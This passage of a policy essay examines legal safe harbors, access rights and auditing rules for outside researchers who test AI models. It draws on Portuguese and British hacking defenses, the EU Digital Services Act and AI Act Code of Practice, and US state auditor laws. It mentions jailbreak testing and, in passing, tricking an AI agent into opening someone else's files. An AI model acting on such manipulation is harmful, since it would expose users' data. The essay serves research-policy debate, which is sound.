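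Universities already review research involving people and could take on some of the vetting, though an ethics board may know little about jailbreaks. A small nonprofit would need funding, which developers could provide as long as it didn't depend on whom the nonprofit approved.

Companies' reluctance may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Klyman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some companies supported safe harbors but many of their legal teams were risk-averse. Several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government compelled them to.

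## Safe harbors and access rights set by law

A law could protect researchers even from developers that refuse to offer a safe harbor themselves. It could void a ban on jailbreaking when the user is testing a model in good faith, much as the Consumer Review Fairness Act voids bans on customers' reviews. It could also stop prosecutors from charging testers and stop third parties, such as cloud hosts, from suing them, which a developer's promise cannot do.

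No law appears to do all of this for a team like the one in the self-harm study. Several governments have passed or proposed laws that do part of it, mostly for security researchers, people who study social media, and evaluators chosen by a company or government.

### A defense for security researchers

A *statutory defense* lets someone who has committed a forbidden act avoid conviction if they meet conditions written into the law. In December 2025, Portugal adopted a similar rule in Decree-Law 125/2025, which exempts some good-faith hacking from punishment. The same month, Dan Jarvis, Britain's security minister, promised a defense under the Computer Misuse Act, the country's main anti-hacking law, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025).

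The British plan turned out to be much narrower. In May 2026, people briefed on it described the details to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, which reported them in *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*.

| | Portugal, 2025 law | Britain, as planned in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who meets the conditions | British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, about 300 people |
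| What they may do | Only what is needed to find the flaw, without methods such as phishing or overloading a service | Scan systems connected to the internet, in person |
| After finding a flaw | Report it at once to the owner and the national cybersecurity center, and delete any data within ten days of the fix | Stop immediately |
| Payment | Nothing beyond normal professional pay | Not reported |

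Neither version suits AI testing well. Both concern security vulnerabilities, which may not include a chatbot's dangerous advice. The British rule, like some companies' bounty rules, would require the team to stop the self-harm study at the first dangerous answer. If the Portuguese rule applied to chatbot transcripts, the team would have to delete its evidence soon after the company fixed the problem, and nobody could check the results.

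The British plan also does not address AI tools that search for flaws on their own, according to The Record. An accredited person must carry out the test personally, so it's unclear whether the defense would cover a researcher who left an AI agent running overnight.

A criminal defense also does not protect a tester from losing an account or being sued over the terms of service. It would help an AI tester mainly in cases that look most like hacking, such as returning after a ban or tricking an AI agent into opening someone else's files.

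Canada enacted a cybersecurity law in June 2026 that has no safe harbor for outside researchers, *Policy Pulse* reports.

*Frontier AI Auditing* asks policymakers and developers to adopt "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith AI safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established best practices. It adds that the safe harbors should avoid a "liability gap", which presumably means that someone should still be legally liable when careless testing harms people.

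That condition makes sense for a professional auditor who examines a company's internal records. It is harder to apply to an artist checking whether an image model copies films, because that kind of test may have no established practice. A law could address this by listing a few basic duties that anyone can follow, such as protecting private data and reporting serious flaws.

### A right to data that a contract can't defeat

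The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to certain data instead of a legal defense. Under Article 40, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualifying researchers access data that is already public on their services. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and study risks to the EU public. Researchers at nonprofit groups can qualify without a university post.

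In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. The Commission objected that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from independently accessing public data, including by scraping, and found that X's application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The rest of the fine concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its advertising database. X has challenged the decision.

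X relied on its ban on scraping when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in the United States. A European regulator has since fined X in part for a similar ban, which it treated as a breach of the law. American researchers can argue in court that such a term is unenforceable, but eligible researchers in Europe can cite the regulator's decision.

The right wouldn't help chatbot testers much, even if a chatbot with a large search function counted as a search engine. It covers what people can already see on a service, and other users' conversations with a chatbot are private. The self-harm team also needs permission to create new data by sending ten thousand prompts, rather than a copy of existing data.

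Article 40 has a second route, for data that isn't public. A researcher at a research organization applies to a national regulator, which checks the project and sends the request to the company. A team could use this route to ask a covered service for its own figures on a risk, such as how often users received harmful material. An equivalent law for AI could let the regulator approve a test plan and order the developer to leave the team's account open until the test ends.

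### Outside evaluation as a duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks to the public that come from those models' advanced abilities. Regulators will presume that a developer complies with the Act if it follows a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

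The Code generally requires companies to include outside evaluators when testing a model. A company can skip them if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The second exemption could become an easy excuse while qualified evaluators are scarce. But the company must justify either exemption in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

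The final text also protects evaluators from retaliation. Under Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies that sign must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things after a model's release:

- the most capable version on the market, as far as the risk in question is concerned
- that version's written reasoning, if it produces any
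- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.

Signatories may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. This is both a legal and a technical safe harbor, since technical retaliation would most naturally include closing or throttling an account. Signatories also need the evaluators' permission to train models on the test prompts or answers, so a developer can't just teach its next model to pass the same test.

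In return, evaluators may not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days. The company can ask for longer only when "exceptionally necessary", for example if publication would materially increase the risk.

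These conditions are better for researchers than most voluntary promises. The word "intentionally" protects an evaluator who crashes a service by accident, and the 30-day limit prevents the indefinite wait possible under Anthropic's bounty policy. A company might still exaggerate the danger of publishing a paper to get more time, and the Code doesn't specify who would settle the dispute.

The larger weakness is that companies choose the evaluators. They must publish their criteria for assessing applications, which should make favoritism easier to spot, but they decide how many people to accept. The ban on retaliation appears in the same passage and refers to "the independent external evaluators", so the most natural reading is that it covers only those the company accepted. An uninvited team could argue that it is also independent and external, but a company might well reject that argument.

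The self-harm study might not qualify even with an invitation, because the access is for studying systemic risks. The Code names four: weapons such as biological ones, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other risks, which could include self-harm among teenagers because it is a serious public health problem. But the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to confine these duties to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Self-harm may fall outside that limit, because much weaker models can also give bad advice about it.

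### When the regulator runs the test

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It doesn't need the company's consent, and the company can't choose the experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed rules and took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

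The Commission may demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, even if this exceeds the access that the company's own employees have. Companies must remove any constraint that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This rule seems to cover filters that block the experts' prompts and suspensions for sending them.

The Commission can also order a company to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, a protection ordinary testers don't have. Fines for breaking the Act's rules on these models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains.

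Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, criticized an earlier draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Unlike that draft, the final rules require experts to declare their interests. They also let the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

The Commission did not adopt Uuk's proposal to bar experts from taking jobs with AI developers for a year after their appointment. Its final rules on experts require it to consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, while the EU's medicines agency looks back three years. Uuk accepted that strict rules could leave too few qualified people, and suggested letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, provided they had no current ties.

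He also asked the Commission to publish summaries of its findings and to give independent researchers a formal way to submit evidence. Neither idea appears in the final rules on evaluations, experts, or the opening and closing of proceedings. The experts must keep sensitive information confidential, so the public might learn little even from a thorough test. Without a formal channel, the self-harm team could still email its results to the AI Office, but the office wouldn't have to respond.

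### Testing for images that are illegal to make

A company's permission can't protect a tester who produces illegal images. In Britain, as in many other countries, making a sexual image of a child is a serious crime, even with AI. A researcher who tests whether an image model will produce such an image could therefore commit that crime if the model does.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize chosen AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. The tests could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent. At the time, even a developer checking its own safeguards before release faced legal risk.

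There is a strong case here for letting the government choose the testers. The material is harmful in itself and easy to copy, and people who want it have an obvious reason to pose as researchers. The few people who do this work also need secure computers and psychological support. A general defense for anyone acting in good faith would be much harder to police.

This approach still excludes almost all outsiders. An artist who suspects that an image model produces abuse images can't safely confirm it and would have to report the suspicion to an authorized organization. The law should therefore make sure that these organizations accept tips from the public and can test any widely available model, even if its developer objects.

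### American laws about auditors

In March 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended that the federal government require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI systems where needed. Congress hasn't created a general requirement of that kind. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

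The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state laws, federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Its companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), describes the main types of proposal. Some would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would create a single testing body, have the government approve models before release, place outsiders inside the companies, or license private assessors, often called *independent verification organizations*.

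All of these set up formal assessment by someone with an official role. They could produce much better information about AI models, but they don't by themselves give a researcher with an ordinary account any right to test those models.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Its SB 315 applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must hire an auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that they check whether a company followed its own published safety framework, not whether the model is dangerous or its safeguards work. A company whose framework never mentioned self-harm could pass the audit with a chatbot that does badly in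 the university team's study.

The Illinois law has a safe harbor for developers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer can rely on a federal standard instead of the state's rules if the standard has matching requirements for risk assessments and audits. A researcher who saw the term "safe harbor" in a headline could easily think it protects researchers.

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets out how verification organizations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version of SB 813 would have given certified companies some protection from liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

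A federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, circulated in June 2026, would require large developers to undergo twice-yearly audits by state-licensed verification organizations. It would also shield those organizations from liability, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The draft comes closest of these measures to a safe harbor for testers, but it would protect only licensed ones. None of the protections in these accounts covers someone who tests a model uninvited.

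### Cover for attackers

The British government reportedly worries that a broad defense would give malicious hackers legal cover. The industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result, according to The Record. This is some evidence that prosecutions would not collapse, but it comes from people who want the law changed, and a lack of reported trouble is weaker evidence than a study.

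A legal defense for AI testers could also be fairly narrow and still be useful. Like a company's promise not to sue, it could depend on what testers did with any dangerous answers they got from the model. A legislature could require people to register their projects before testing whether a model gives weapons instructions, while letting anyone study bias or bad medical advice.

Some British researchers already have an informal version of this protection. One told The Record that a senior police officer had advised them not to worry about having accessed a criminal's network, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may well be right, but a university's lawyers can't approve a project based on informal advice.

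### Trade secrets

Companies have a stronger objection to access rights than to legal defenses. A legal defense gives researchers no confidential information, since a team testing a model's responses about self-harm would see the same answers as any other user. With a right to inspect weights or internal test results, a careless expert could leak something worth billions of dollars.

Under the Digital Services Act, a company can ask a regulator to change a request for non-public data if complying would expose trade secrets or weaken the service's security. The company must propose another way to provide the information, and the regulator decides. The AI Act's implementing rules require experts to have adequate security before the Commission appoints them. These rules don't eliminate the risks of sharing information, but they prevent a company from refusing access just by claiming confidentiality.

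### Who counts as a researcher

A law that protects researchers has to define who they are, and a government might do so in a way that excludes its critics. The definition could also unintentionally favor large firms. In Britain, about 300 people could use the planned legal defense, roughly 0.4 percent of the country's cybersecurity workforce. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said that tying protection to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

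The EU could face a milder form of this problem. The AI Office is developing a system to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Scores would help expose evaluators that are unqualified or too friendly to the companies they evaluate. But if companies start requiring a high score before granting access, a new group with an unusual method may never get the access it needs to earn one.

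Supporters of accreditation reasonably argue that somebody has to check the auditors. If an audit lets a company sell its model or avoid liability, the company has an incentive to look for a lenient auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several tiers of accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it, modeled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that without such checks, third-party assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

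Using government staff instead of private firms would avoid some of these conflicts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry. But the government would need enough staff to finish assessments on time. Under one framework the institute examined, a developer could release its model anyway if the government's evaluators missed their deadline.

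These arguments for licensing apply to people who see company secrets, handle illegal images or sign a certificate that others rely on, but not to a university team that sends prompts from an ordinary account and publishes its method. Anyone can check that team's work, and the company shows the team only what it shows its customers. A law could protect such a team by extending the EU Code's ban on legal and technical retaliation, with its five conditions, to anyone who tests a publicly available model.
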